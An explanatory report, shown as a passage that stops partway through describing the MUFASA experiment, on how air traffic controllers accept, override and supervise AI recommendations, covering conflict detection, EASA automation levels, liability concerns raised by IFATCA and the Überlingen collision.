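# Human-AI teaming in air traffic control: how controllers accept, override and correct AI recommendations

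## What controllers do and where AI recommendations enter their work

Licensed air traffic controllers keep aircraft a safe distance apart and move them through controlled airspace in good order. They work for organisations such as NATS in the United Kingdom and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States, which already give them software that predicts where aircraft will be some minutes from now. Research teams are now building AI systems that recommend a particular instruction for a particular aircraft, or begin to carry one out, while the controller stays responsible for the result.

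### Sectors, clearances and minimum distances

Each provider divides its airspace into sectors, which are blocks with geographical edges and a range of altitudes. For *Trust & Air Traffic Control*, Procter and Rouncefield (2026) observed and interviewed controllers in two UK operations rooms. A controller there must train and qualify on a specific sector before taking charge of it, and control traffic for at least 14 hours a month to keep the qualification. One person talks to the aircraft in the sector, while a planner works out with the neighbouring sectors how each flight will cross the boundary.

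American centres split the work in much the same way. The FAA's *Section 10. Team Position Responsibilities* assigns radio communication with aircraft to the "radar position", and the telephone lines to other sectors and most of the coordination to the "radar associate". The split is loose, though. Ensuring separation is the first duty listed for both positions, one person may do both jobs when traffic allows, and the whole team is responsible for the sector.

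Before a flight passes from one sector to the next, controllers in the two sectors agree on the heading and level at which it will arrive. They call this agreement a coordination, and Procter and Rouncefield (2025), in *Trustworthy AI*, note that controllers regard handing over an aircraft in any other state as bad controlling. A solution that removes a conflict but delivers the aircraft at the wrong level only moves the problem to the next sector.

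Controllers steer traffic with clearances, which are instructions or permissions to a pilot, such as a new heading, level or speed. Levels are in hundreds of feet, so flight level 350 is 35,000 feet. Safety comes first, but controllers also try to get aircraft through quickly and to issue as few clearances as they can, because each one adds work for both controller and pilot.

In en-route airspace, where aircraft cruise between airports, any two aircraft must be at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically (*Joint Air Traffic Flow and Capacity Management via Answer Set Programming*, 2026). The FAA's *Section 5. Radar Separation* requires 5 miles below flight level 600 and 10 miles at or above it, but allows 3 miles in some designated areas with good surveillance. Controllers usually add a buffer to the minimum to allow for slow turns and imprecise predictions,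 and *Solution space path planning* (2026) includes this practice in its model of the task.

A conflict is a predicted breach of these minima. Suppose two airliners are cruising at flight level 350 on tracks that cross at right angles, both at 480 knots, or 8 nautical miles a minute. One is 80 miles from the crossing point and the other 84. If neither changes course or speed, they will be nearest to each other in a little over ten minutes, when the first is 2 miles past the crossing point and the second 2 miles short of it. The smallest distance between them, about 2.8 miles, is the closest point of approach (CPA). Since it is under 5 miles and the aircraft are at the same level, the pair is in conflict.

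If the second airliner had been 88 miles out, the CPA would have been about 5.7 miles, which is legal but close enough that a controller would want to monitor it. Controllers call a pair "relevant traffic" when it may need an instruction, and they start thinking about such pairs at ranges far beyond the minimum. No formal rule defines which pairs count. Gould, De Ath and colleagues (2025) needed one to generate training scenarios in *AirTrafficGen*, so they asked controllers and chose a threshold of 20 nautical miles for aircraft whose ranges of levels overlap.

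### One conflict, from first warning to readback

The two airliners would probably show up first on a conflict probe, which European documents call medium-term conflict detection. This tool projects flights forward, typically up to about 20 minutes, and flags pairs that will come too close. SESAR JU, the European Union's research partnership for air traffic management, describes a version that also lets controllers filter the traffic to focus on the flights that matter. Some probes have a "what-if" function that lets the controller try a new level or route on the screen and see which conflicts it would create before saying anything to the pilot.

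In the UK tools that Procter and Rouncefield describe, the probe bases its predictions on the clearances that controllers have issued and entered. If a controller turns an aircraft but forgets to enter the turn, the probe predicts a path the aircraft is no longer following. Controllers therefore learn in training never to base a decision on a tool alone, and experienced controllers check one display against another when something looks odd.

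Controllers also learn which warnings to disregard. One told Procter and Rouncefield that at least half of the potential conflicts a tool showed for a climbing aircraft "were never conflicts", and that the skill was in weeding them out. Another said a tool was 90% "spot on". Both figures are recollections about unnamed and perhaps different tools, not measured error rates. But they show that controllers were judging machine output long before anyone proposed an AI teammate.

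If nobody acts on the probe, a second system, short-term conflict alert, serves as a safety net. It works mainly from surveillance data, and SESAR JU gives its warning time as up to two minutes. Two minutes before the breach, the two airliners are still some 27 miles apart but closing at 11 miles a minute, so the controller must assess the alert at once and act. Designers have to balance late warnings against false ones, which is hardest near airports, where aircraft turn often and the minima are smaller. One remedy, described in SESAR JU's *Enhanced short-term conflict alert (STCA) with down-linked parameters*, is to feed in data from the aircraft itself, such as the level the pilot has selected.

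Normally the controller has resolved the conflict well before that. She could descend one airliner to flight level 340, which leaves the CPA at 2.8 miles but separates the two by 1,000 feet vertically, or she could turn one to pass behind the other. Either choice has to work for the other aircraft nearby and for coordination with the next sector. According to Gould and colleagues, it also has to stay safe if the radio fails and the pilot never hears the follow-up instruction. Two competent controllers can easily choose differently.

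She then speaks the clearance, and the pilot reads it back so she can check that the pilot heard the right number for the right aircraft. The FAA explicitly requires the tower position that delivers clearances to verify this readback. Someone on the sector team also enters the new clearance into the computer, and the probe recalculates.

### Where an AI system can enter

An AI system can enter this chain at three places, and what the controller has left to do differs a good deal between them.

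An AI tool can detect conflicts between aircraft and leave the controller to find the solution. Machine learning might predict climb rates or turns better than today's conflict probes do, with fewer spurious warnings.

An AI system can recommend an action, such as "descend the northbound aircraft to flight level 340", which the controller accepts, changes or rejects. She judges the system's solution instead of searching for one herself. This may be quicker, or slower if the advisory is strange and she has to work out what it is for.

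The AI can also act under supervision. Procter and Rouncefield describe a possible arrangement in which an agent (software that chooses and issues actions itself) controls the sector and the controller steps in when a proposed action looks wrong. They present this and the advisory arrangement as two likely uses, and say that the details of any deployment remain open.

A design for such an agent exists. Kent, De Ath and colleagues (2026), in *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control*, describe Agent Mallard, which belongs to Project Bluebird, a partnership between NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute. Mallard does not learn its tactics by trial and error. It works from a ranked list of standard manoeuvres that controllers helped to draw up, and its cycle repeats every few seconds:

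1. It makes an efficient plan for each aircraft, as if there were no other traffic.
2. It simulates up to an hour of flight under varied wind, slow pilot responses and a 15-minute loss of radio contact.
3. Where two aircraft come too close, it tries a manoeuvre from the list, such as moving both onto parallel lanes, and simulates the whole sector again to see whether the fix has caused a new conflict.
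4. When it finds a plan that is safe for everyone, it issues the clearances as the right moments arrive.

The designers chose rules partly because, they argue, agents that learn by reinforcement tend to issue streams of tiny heading and speed changes, which burden pilots and do not suit voice radio. Mallard is easier to understand but narrower in scope, because it assumes airspace with fixed, satellite-guided lanes. The evidence so far consists of preliminary walkthroughs with UK controllers and first tests on simplified scenarios in a simulator, so Mallard is a detailed proposal that is still far from operational use.

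*Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) assesses agents against the criteria for trainee controllers, but its test leaves out part of the job. The test covers keeping aircraft separated, resolving conflicts and allowing for aircraft performance. It covers coordination only partly, because it fixes the agreements with neighbouring sectors in advance and excludes arranging with the next sector to hand over an aircraft on a heading. An agent could therefore do well on the test without showing much of what a planner does day to day.

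### Controllers and traffic managers

Public discussion tends to group different tasks under "AI in air traffic control." Scientific American's *Can AI Replace Air Traffic Controllers?*, for example, moves within a few lines from controllers scanning runways by eye to flight planning around weather to collision avoidance on board aircraft. Much of the confusion comes from mixing up the controller's job with the traffic manager's.

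Traffic managers plan flows, routes and schedules over a wide area but do not separate individual aircraft. They try to keep any sector from receiving more flights than its controllers can handle. *Joint Air Traffic Flow and Capacity Management via Answer Set Programming* lists staff competence, shift planning, sector shape, thunderstorms and strikes among the factors that change this limit. Because airlines file flight plans before departure, traffic managers can see an overload coming in time to deal with it, for example by delaying or rerouting some flights.

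A tool that recommends those delays may well use the same kind of AI as one that recommends a descent. But a bad delay recommendation usually wastes time or overworks a sector, and a controller is still there to keep the aircraft apart. The controller of the two airliners has only minutes to notice a bad recommendation. A flow tool's good record is therefore weak evidence about how controllers would fare with advisories on individual aircraft.

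### What "teaming" means

In air traffic control, human-AI teaming means that a controller and an AI system work on the same traffic towards a shared goal, each depending on what the other does. *Human-AI Teaming* (Van Droogenbroeck, Rankova and colleagues, 2025) identifies roughly these common elements in the literature and notes that no definition is universally accepted.

Sources differ substantially on what counts as human-AI teaming. *Artificial Intelligence Concept Paper Issue 2* (2024), from EASA, the European Union's aviation safety regulator, ties teaming to systems that take decisions automatically under human oversight, the middle of its three levels of AI. By that definition, a tool that only recommends looks more like assistance. *Human-AI Hybrid Paradigm for Collaborative Air Traffic Management Systems*, by Pham, Ali and colleagues, uses "teaming" for a fixed division of labour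 and prefers "hybrid" where roles shift from moment to moment. *Unraveling Human-AI Teaming* (2025) sets the most demanding standard, that the agent should do both the task work and the team work of a human member.

Procter and Rouncefield saw controllers keep track of how busy their colleagues were and adapt to it. Controllers used shortcuts and left some agreements unspoken with familiar, experienced colleagues, but spelled things out for newcomers. It would be hard to build software that adapts to its users in these ways.

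Some of the people building these tools still see teaming as an aspiration. Van Droogenbroeck and colleagues ran a workshop with twenty practitioners from JARVIS, a European project developing digital assistants for cockpits, control rooms and airports. The practitioners described their current products as "a clever tool delivering information" and saw several steps between that and a teammate. One asked whether anyone wanted a teammate at all, or just a smart system. The session lasted 25 minutes and the participants were developers and managers, so it shows how builders regard their own products but provides little evidence of what controllers want. Kirwan et al. (2024) reach a similar conclusion from a human-factors perspective. They describe the AI in aviation so far as "just more automation", with the human firmly in command, and expect real partnership within the next decade.

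### Four words for how controllers respond

Acceptance refers to how a controller responds to a single advisory. If the system recommends flight level 340 for a northbound airliner and the controller assigns flight level 330 instead, she has changed the advisory.

Acceptability is whether, and under what conditions, controllers are willing to work with a system. It differs from how often they accept the system's advisories. A controller might accept nine advisories in ten on a quiet night but not want the tool switched on when thunderstorms are scattering the traffic. Someone who likes a tool may also reject much of what it offers. An acceptance rate from a simulation therefore cannot show whether controllers would want the tool at work.

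Over-reliance, also called misuse in the literature, means following automation when it is wrong or gives no alert. In the earlier example of the forgotten turn, the probe shows no conflict because it is predicting the old route, and the controller takes the blank screen as proof that the way is clear.

Under-reliance, or disuse, means rejecting or ignoring automation when it is right. Suppose a controller who has dismissed twenty false warnings during a shift also dismisses the next one, which is real. Only the last dismissal is under-reliance, because the controller was right to ignore the false warnings. How often controllers disagree with a system is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often the system was right.

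## Who decides: dividing authority between controller and machine

When a controller issues a clearance today, she has both the authority to put it into effect and the responsibility for what follows. An AI tool can take over some of that authority by transmitting instructions or reordering a landing sequence, but responsibility stays with people. Kirwan, who works on human factors at the European air navigation organisation EUROCONTROL, points out in *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025) that no court can prosecute an AI and that prosecuting its developers would be legally messy. The more a tool does, the more likely a controller is to answer for decisions she had little part in.

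### From informing to acting

In 1978 Sheridan and Verplank, who were studying remotely operated undersea vehicles, set out ten levels of automation that help describe how authority is divided between controller and machine. At the lowest level the human does everything, and at the highest the computer acts and ignores the human. Most of the argument in air traffic control is about the middle levels, where the computer suggests one option, carries it out if the human approves, or carries it out unless the human objects in time.

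Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each to a different degree. A conflict probe, for instance, does nearly all of the analysis but leaves the choice of action to the controller.

A system that only provides information alerts the controller that two airliners are converging at flight level 350 and leaves her to decide what to do. The display may still mislead her, but neither aircraft changes its flight path until she gives an instruction.

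A system that recommends an action and waits for the controller's consent still makes part of the decision. It might propose flight level 340 for one airliner, for example, and nothing happens unless the controller accepts. How much choice the controller keeps depends on the interface. In MAHALO, a European project that tested machine-learning advisories with controllers, the designers put the advisories into the ordinary clearance menu. According to *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Air Traffic Management* (Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues, 2023), controllers could accept an advisory, adjust it, reject it, or solve the conflict by moving the other aircraft instead. A tool with only "accept" and "reject" buttons would have the same level of automation but leave the controller much less to decide.

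Cocchioni and colleagues recommend that an advisory arrive before the controller has decided what to do. If it comes later, she has a second plan to compare with her own just as she is ready to speak.

A system that acts unless vetoed announces the descent, waits for a set time (the veto window) and then carries it out. The Intelligent Sequence Assistant (ISA), a control tower prototype that the Spanish provider Skyway is developing in the EU research project HAIKU, works this way. ISA uses a neural network to work out the order in which aircraft should use a single runway. If an arrival is flying faster than expected and the gap for a departure closes, ISA moves the arrival up the order, shows the new sequence on the controller's electronic flight strips, and gives a reason if she asks for one. Kirwan reports that ISA implements the change if the controller does nothing for a short period.

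Finally, a system can perform all four functions while the controller supervises and steps in when something looks wrong. The pilot may already be flying the descent by the time she notices it, in which case she can only correct it.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the action | If the controller does nothing | Approximate EASA level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informs | Controller | The conflict remains | 1A |
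| Recommends and waits | Controller, from or against a proposal | The conflict remains | 1B |
| Acts unless vetoed | System, subject to her veto | The system's action takes effect | 2A |
| Acts under supervision | System | The system carries on | 2A to 3A, depending on how closely she supervises |

The third column probably matters most for safety. If a distracted controller misses a recommendation that needs her consent, the conflict remains, though the short-term conflict alert may still catch it. If she misses a veto window, the system's choice goes through even if it is wrong. But when she is overloaded and the system is right, only the veto arrangement resolves the conflict. Which arrangement is safer depends on how often the system is wrong, how often she would catch the error, and how much harm a delay does, none of which a scale of automation measures.

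High automation does not require AI. In its *Automation roadmap*, the SESAR Joint Undertaking expects simple tasks to be highly automated without AI and more complex ones to use it. Some designs change how authority is divided between controller and machine during a shift, as the experimental assistant CODA does with its three modes.

### An agent that advises, or one that runs the sector

Procter and Rouncefield expect agents in the UK to have two uses, advising the controller and running the sector under her supervision. These uses are far apart on this range.

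A controller who receives advisories is still directing the traffic herself, so she knows why an aircraft is on a particular heading and what she agreed with the next sector. She can compare an advisory with her own at least half-formed plan. A controller who supervises an agent has to learn these things by watching, and she needs to know them most when the agent makes a mistake.

An agent such as Mallard is harder to supervise because it renews its plan every few seconds. A supervisor who found a planned descent sensible a minute ago cannot assume that it is still in the plan, or that the reasons for it still hold. She would need a display that shows what has changed since she last looked, rather than one that shows only the current plan.

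The argument for a supervised agent is that providers want to handle more traffic with the controllers they have, and an adviser may not save much work if the controller has to consider and answer every advisory. But a supervised agent saves work only if the controller checks its actions less thoroughly than she would plan her own. If she checks everything, she repeats the agent's work, and if she checks only a sample, she depends on the agent for the rest. Procter and Rouncefield argue that the interface should help controllers judge an agent's reliability in real time. Better displays can make checking easier, but they seem unlikely to completely remove the trade-off between saving work and checking thoroughly.

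Both arrangements also change the team. If an AI assistant replaces one of the two controllers at a sector, the other loses a colleague who might have noticed her mistakes. Procter and Rouncefield also warn that controllers may lose skill under the supervisory arrangement, which is one reason they suggest that controllers keep doing some of the work by hand.

### What EASA's levels require

EASA's AI roadmap sorts AI applications into four broad levels by the relationship between the system and its human user (restated in EASA, 2026). At Level 0, the AI gathers and analyses information without dealing directly with a user or feeding into a decision. At Level 1, it assists the user. At Level 2, it takes decisions or actions automatically under human oversight, and at Level 3 it operates with limited or no human intervention in real time. Levels 1 to 3 each have an A and a B grade. In Kirwan's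 summary, a person can still intervene at 3A but not at 3B.

The boundary between 2A and 2B has attracted the most attention. EASA's 2024 concept paper describes 2A as cooperation. The system helps the user reach her own goal, follows a division of tasks that the designers fixed beforehand, and reports what it has decided or done. It does not need to share her understanding of the traffic, and communication is incidental. EASA describes 2B as collaboration, for which communication is essential. The user and the system work jointly towards a common goal, share their understanding of the situation, and can change both the strategy and the division of tasks as they go.

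The *allocation scheme* is the full set of tasks that could go to either the human or the system, and the *allocation pattern* is who has which task at a given moment. EASA illustrates these terms with an aircraft's altitude control, but they also apply to air traffic control. Suppose a provider allows an assistant to handle level changes and transfers to the next radio frequency, but never headings. That is the scheme, and it stays fixed at both 2A and 2B. At 2A the provider also fixes the pattern in advance, for example by giving the assistant frequency transfers at all times and level changes only at night. At 2B the controller and the assistant can change the pattern as conditions change, for example when a thunderstorm arrives in the afternoon.

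EASA adds that a task may belong to the user or to the system, but never to both at once. The rule is meant to keep responsibilities distinct, and in a sector it would help prevent the controller and the system from sending contradictory clearances to the same aircraft. For that, the controller always has to know which tasks are hers. This is fairly easy when the division of tasks is fixed and much harder when it changes, so 2B needs better communication because it is more flexible.

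IFATCA's *ATCO skills with the use of Artificial Intelligence and legal liability* (2025), a working paper from the international federation of air traffic controllers' (ATCOs') associations, lists several of EASA's objectives for oversight. Where procedures require someone to validate a decision, the system should be able to ask the user for a cross-check. It should also be able to process a rejection and act on it. A tool that proposed the same descent ten seconds after the controller rejected it would presumably not meet this objective. For effective collaboration, EASA also wants systems that can diagnose unusual situations, assess solutions the user suggests, and negotiate.

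Another EASA objective has the system oversee the controller. It should be able to detect poor decision-making by the user in a time-critical situation, then alert and assist her. EASA does not go beyond assistance, so the controller can still overrule the alert. But a controller who is told with 40 seconds left that her decision is poor is under a lot of pressure to change it.

EASA asks for explanations that give understandable, reliable and relevant information, with "the appropriate level of detail and with appropriate timing". It distinguishes explanations for developers and accident investigators, who want the inner workings in depth, from operational explanations for controllers and pilots, who want to anticipate what the system will do and understand a particular action. If a system acts unless the controller vetoes the action, the explanation must arrive early enough and be short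 enough for the controller to read it and still have time to use the veto.

Kirwan sees the step from 2A to 2B as the critical threshold. When he wrote in 2025, no AI system in civil aviation both shared tasks with pilots or controllers on its own initiative and could negotiate and change priorities. He may be drawing the line too late. He describes a 2A agent as one that completes tasks when the operator demands them, yet he puts ISA in 2A even though it acts without such a demand. For a tower controller, the change from a system that waits for approval to one that acts unless the controller objects is arguably bigger than the start of negotiation, and it can happen within a single grade.

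The UK's supervised agent is also hard to assign to a level. If the controller follows each action closely and can stop it, the arrangement fits Level 2. If she watches several sectors and steps in occasionally, it is closer to 3A. The software could be identical in both cases, because the level depends on staffing and procedure, which the provider can change after the software is in service.

### How far the rules have got

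The 2024 concept paper is guidance, and EASA describes its contents as a first set of objectives that are neither definitive nor detailed. It covers only machine learning with models frozen at the time of approval, and it excludes reinforcement learning and Level 3. It would largely not apply to Mallard, which is rule-based.

In June, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of the paper to fill these gaps. It adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI (rule-based and logic-based methods). It also explores Level 3 applications, in which the human user may be remote or absent. EASA took comments until 12 August.

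EASA took its first step towards rules on AI on 10 November 2025, when it published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07. EASA describes the notice as detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness, intended for use across aviation. Bailey (2025), in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*, reported that a second notice would follow in 2026 to add the general framework to the regulations for each domain. EASA's paper for the September 2026 conference still described the 2025 notice as a proposal and did not list a second notice among the agency's recent work.

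The EU's AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, affects air traffic control mostly through these specifications. Article 108 of the Act amends the Basic Regulation, the EU's general law on aviation safety. EASA drafted the 2025 notice in response to Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act, which sets out the requirements for high-risk AI, including human oversight. A provider that wants to introduce an AI adviser will therefore deal mostly with EASA's version of those requirements.

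Kirwan reads the Act as ruling out large language models, the technology behind chatbots, in safety-critical systems, but EASA does not seem to regard the matter as closed. Its concept paper includes these models in the scope of the roadmap, and EASA put them on the programme of its AI conference in September 2026.

EU Regulation 2017/373 already requires a provider of air traffic services to assess the safety of a change to its "functional system", and the competent authority approves the complete change. The regulation defines a functional system as a combination of procedures, people and equipment, so the change includes the veto window, the staffing level and the controller's training as well as the software.

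The United States differs because the FAA both regulates aviation and runs air traffic control, so it will buy and operate many of the tools it also has to judge. Its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance concentrates more on safety than on human factors, in Kirwan's view, and firmly opposes treating AI as a person. EASA is less strict about vocabulary and builds Level 2 around "teaming", though it notes that a system represents the situation without being aware of it. *Human Factors Guidance for the Integration of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (Smith, Roth and colleagues, 2025) addresses the human side for the FAA's own systems. Procter and Rouncefield cite it among the works that warn that controllers' skills can fade when they only supervise.

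### Überlingen: two instructions and no clear priority

Late on 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154 passenger jet and a Boeing 757 freighter were converging at flight level 360 near Überlingen in southern Germany. Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic control provider, controlled that airspace from Zurich, where one controller was working two positions while his colleague rested. Maintenance work had disabled the main telephone lines and the visual conflict alert on his display.

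The controller noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend 43 seconds before the collision. Seven seconds later, the two aircraft's onboard collision avoidance systems (TCAS) issued coordinated commands for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew obeyed. The Tupolev's crew had already started descending on the controller's instruction, which he then repeated, and they kept descending. The aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on board.

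The aircraft would probably have missed each other if both crews had followed the controller or both had followed TCAS. The controller did not know that TCAS had issued commands, because his display did not show them and the Boeing's crew reported their descent only seconds before the collision. In its 2004 report, the German accident investigation bureau (BFU) named the controller's late instruction and the Tupolev crew's decision to follow it instead of TCAS as immediate causes. It also found that the aviation system had not properly integrated TCAS, and that the rules and manuals for pilots were incomplete and partly contradictory. For years, Skyguide's management had tolerated having only one controller on duty at night.

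International procedures now require a pilot to follow the TCAS command even if a controller has said the opposite. Once the pilot reports the command, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports being clear of the conflict. While the manoeuvre lasts, the controller is not responsible for separating that aircraft from others the manoeuvre affects.

Aviation has already accepted an automatic system, TCAS, whose commands to pilots take priority over the controller's. It did so for a narrow task with a few seconds to spare, and it transferred responsibility along with authority. This counts against the idea that human priority is always the safe default. With under a minute left, a clear rule about whom to obey may matter more than who has the better judgement. But TCAS is conventional software with a small set of commands, so the case does not show that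 an AI agent should have priority over a controller in planning a sector.

An AI agent could recreate the problem. Suppose the agent sends a pilot an instruction to descend by data link, and the controller, who disagrees, tells the pilot by radio to maintain level. The pilot now has two conflicting instructions from the ground. EASA's rule against giving one task to two parties would forbid this, but when a controller overrides an agent, both have the same task for a few seconds unless the system withdraws the agent's authority as soon as the controller speaks.

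### When "the human decides" is true

EASA warns that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, though designers often answer worries about AI in the control room by promising that the human makes the final decision. The agency asks authorities to check whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal operations as well as normal ones.

Charles Billings, who worked on cockpit automation at NASA in the 1990s, argued that the human must be in command, that she must be involved to command effectively, and that she must be informed to be involved. Kirwan repeats this argument. It implies that a controller who isn't informed can't be in command, even if the operations manual gives her final authority.

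Time is the easiest of these conditions to quantify. A veto is little use unless it leaves the controller time to act on a different solution. Suppose, for illustration, that the short-term conflict alert goes off two minutes before the airliners lose separation. The clearance and readback might take 15 seconds, and the crew might need another 15 to start the descent. Descending 1,000 feet at 1,500 feet a minute takes 40 seconds. That leaves the controller 50 seconds to notice the alert, understand it and choose a response. If the system announces its own solution with a 30-second veto window, and she needs all 30 seconds to decide that the solution is bad, she has 20 seconds to find a better one.

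Whether the controller has enough information is harder to judge, because even a full screen may not provide an independent check. If someone has forgotten to enter a turn, the agent plans from the wrong route, and the plan will look fine on a display that uses the same data. Kirwan suggests giving users a safety overview that the AI has not filtered. A controller would at least need to see the surveillance data separately from the agent's interpretation of it.

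A controller with the authority to reject an advisory also needs a workable alternative. On a quiet night she can reject one easily, since she can turn a single aircraft herself. But if the provider has used the tool to justify 30% more traffic in the sector, she may be free in principle to switch it off yet unable to cope without it. She then loses her authority because of a capacity decision made months earlier by people who never used the software.

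Controllers who tried ISA in simulations said they would probably use it when workload was high, depending on traffic complexity. This is a sensible use of an assistant, but it means they would rely on the veto arrangement when they had the least attention to spare for it.

EASA applies a related test to AI tools that approved organisations use in their work. A tool may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output, but it does if the organisation relies on the output without such a check. The same test should apply to the advisories controllers receive. A controller who clicks "accept" after three seconds has consented to the advisory but has not independently verified it, so a safety case should not count her both as the person who accepts the advisory and as a check on the system.

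### Kirwan's requirements and their trial

Kirwan turns concerns like these into questions for design teams. His 165 requirements cover eight areas, from human-centred design to the organisation's readiness, and 51 of them overlap with EASA's guidance. The largest area, which he calls sense-making, covers whether the user can tell what is happening and why the AI proposes what it does.

Several requirements concern authority: whether the human can reject a task that the AI tries to hand her, whether she makes the final call when the two negotiate, and whether she has enough information to take over safely if the AI gives up control unexpectedly. Another issue is who controls a switch of tasks, which a team could easily overlook if it treats authority as settled once at the start.

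HAIKU's teams tried the set on three prototypes between December 2023 and January 2025. One was ISA, and the other two were for cockpits. FOCUS helps a lone pilot recover from a sudden shock such as a lightning strike, and COMBI proposes alternative airports when weather closes the planned ones. A review usually took a full day with the design team.

The review of FOCUS raised 27 issues for further design work or testing. The team looked again at how the display shows whether the AI is on, whether its support might clash with other alerts, and how the pilot keeps a strategic overview during an emergency. For ISA, the exercise helped most with the details of interaction and with handling errors and failures. All the teams found the exercise worthwhile, and some found it provocative.

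The trial is decent evidence that the questions make designers think of things they had missed, but much weaker evidence about safety. Kirwan both wrote the requirements and reported the trial, the judges were the teams whose products were under review, and nobody compared a prototype built with the list against one built without it. Most of the questions about training and organisational readiness had no answer at that stage of design. Those are the areas where a provider would decide staffing and traffic levels, which determine whether a controller can do without the tool in practice.

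### IFATCA and the price of disagreeing

IFATCA's policy, reproduced in its working paper, is that AI and machine-learning systems should serve only as decision support and "shall not replace the decision of the ATCO". This clearly permits the first two of the four arrangements. It appears to exclude acting under supervision, and a system that treats silence as consent would also be hard to defend under it. IFATCA also says that controllers who are responsible for decisions should always be able to manage their airspace safely when the tools fail.

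Under a further clause, controllers' responsibility should fall as automation increases and their ability to intervene declines. This seems inconsistent with the first demand, because if AI only ever advises, controllers take every decision and their responsibility has no reason to fall. The two demands make more sense if the second is a fallback. IFATCA would prefer machines to stay advisers, but if providers go further, controllers should not carry the same liability with less control. The working paper predicts a strong push to deploy AI for efficiency, in breach of the federation's policies.

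The proportional rule is appealing in principle but hard to apply. "Level of automation" has no agreed unit, and a court would care about what this controller could have done in these 50 seconds. Someone else must also take on the responsibility she gives up. IFATCA points to the provider that introduced the system and the developers who built it, but admits that outside suppliers could make it hard to determine who is responsible for an algorithm. It also accepts that each state's legal system makes the final decision.

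The hardest case is when a controller rejects an advisory she believes is wrong and two aircraft then lose separation. Under IFATCA's policy, she is not responsible for a loss of separation that results from an automated system's resolution advisory, but the policy does not cover a loss that follows her rejecting one. The paper assumes that in practice she would almost certainly be held liable. If controllers believe that, a formally optional advisory becomes close to an order, because they have a defence for a loss of separation only if they followed the advisory.

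Kirwan writes that a court could ask a controller why she failed to see that the AI's advice was faulty, or why she ignored advice that turned out to be sound. He thinks this could be a deal-breaker for unions, because European aviation depends on "just culture", the principle that people who report honest mistakes should not be punished for them. Controllers who fear prosecution over an AI's advice may file fewer reports, which would make it harder to tell how often the advice is wrong.

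IFATCA says controllers should be free not to use an AI tool until liability is settled. It wants them involved from the first discussion of what a tool is for, and complains that developers tend to bring them in at the simulation or validation stage, when the division of authority is already part of the design. IFATCA (2025) also opposes licensing controllers solely on the equipment they use, arguing that this undervalues the skill and knowledge they need in all possible situations. A controller licensed only for the assisted version of the job would have no fallback when she rejected the assistance.

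IFATCA represents controllers, whose jobs and legal exposure are at stake, so it has an interest in keeping the machine's role small. But its question about the rejected advisory does not depend on that interest, and neither EASA's levels nor Kirwan's requirements answer it. Kirwan suggests arguing invented cases in mock legal proceedings now, before an accident leads to the first real case.

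## Why controllers accept, adjust or reject a recommended solution

Most conflicts have more than one safe solution, so a controller can reject an advisory that would have worked and still be doing her job well. Suppose two airliners are cruising at the same level at 480 knots, one flying east and the other north, and each is 40 nautical miles from the point where their tracks cross. If neither turns, they will both reach that point in five minutes.

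### How big a turn

The CPA depends on two quantities: r, the position of the northbound aircraft relative to the eastbound one, and v, its relative velocity. As long as the two are still getting closer,

CPA distance = |r × v| / |v|

In two dimensions, r × v is the eastward part of r times the northward part of v, minus the northward part of r times the eastward part of v. The northbound aircraft is 40 miles east and 40 miles south of the other, so r is (40, −40). Both fly 8 miles a minute, so v is (−8, 8). So r × v is 320 − 320 = 0, and the CPA is also zero.

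If the controller turns the eastbound aircraft 15 degrees to the right so that it passes behind the other, the relative velocity becomes roughly (−7.7, 10.1). Then r × v is about 94 and the length of v is about 12.7, so the CPA is 94 / 12.7, or 7.4 miles. The table compares three turns, assuming for simplicity that the aircraft changes heading instantly.

| Turn | CPA | Distance from original track at that moment |
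|---|---|---|
| 10 degrees | 4.9 miles | 6.4 miles |
| 15 degrees | 7.4 miles | 9.1 miles |
| 20 degrees | 9.8 miles | 11.6 miles |

The 10-degree turn leaves slightly less than the 5-mile minimum separation. The 15- and 20-degree turns are both safe, and controllers differ over which they want. One might prefer 15 degrees for the shorter detour, while another might prefer 20 for the larger buffer.

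The separation also depends on when the controller makes the turn. If she waits until each aircraft is 20 miles from the crossing point, the same turns produce half the separation, and she needs a turn of about 30 degrees to get 7.4 miles. She could instead turn the northbound aircraft, turn both a little, or move one to another level.

Strategic conformance is how closely a system's solution matches the one the controller would have chosen. An advisory to turn an aircraft 15 degrees might match one controller's choice exactly and another's fairly well, while an advisory to climb an aircraft instead may match neither. A solution can closely match the controller's choice and still be poor.

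### MUFASA: controllers' own solutions in disguise

Developers of some earlier conflict-solving tools looked for the mathematically best solution, which was often not the one controllers would have picked. EUROCONTROL's CORA project instead built its tool around solutions that groups of controllers had suggested, but these could still differ from what the individual controller using the tool would have chosen.

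MUFASA, a European research project, avoided this problem by using controllers' own solutions instead of a conflict-solving algorithm. The researchers recorded how each controller solved a set of conflicts, then later showed the controller some of those solutions as if a machine had produced them. Brian Hilburn, Carl Westin and Clark Borst published the experiment in 2014, and Westin describes it at greater length in his doctoral thesis, *Strategic Conformance* (2017).

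Sixteen people from the Shannon control centre in Ireland took part. They averaged two and a half years in the job, though the thesis describes them as experienced. Three were trainees near the end of their on-the-job training, and one worked in a tower.

In the first week, participants solved conflicts by hand in two-minute scenarios. They used a display called the Solution Space Diagram, which draws a ring around the selected aircraft and colours the headings that would lead to a conflict. The researchers rotated each scenario and renamed its entry and exit points, so the same conflict appeared four times but looked different each time.

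After two weeks of preparation, the same controllers worked through the scenarios again with advisories. Half of the advisories repeated the controller's own earlier solutions. The other half came from a colleague who had solved the conflict differently, for example by choosing the other aircraft or turning the other way. Controllers had 15 seconds to accept or reject each advisory. They said afterwards that they had not recognised their own solutions.

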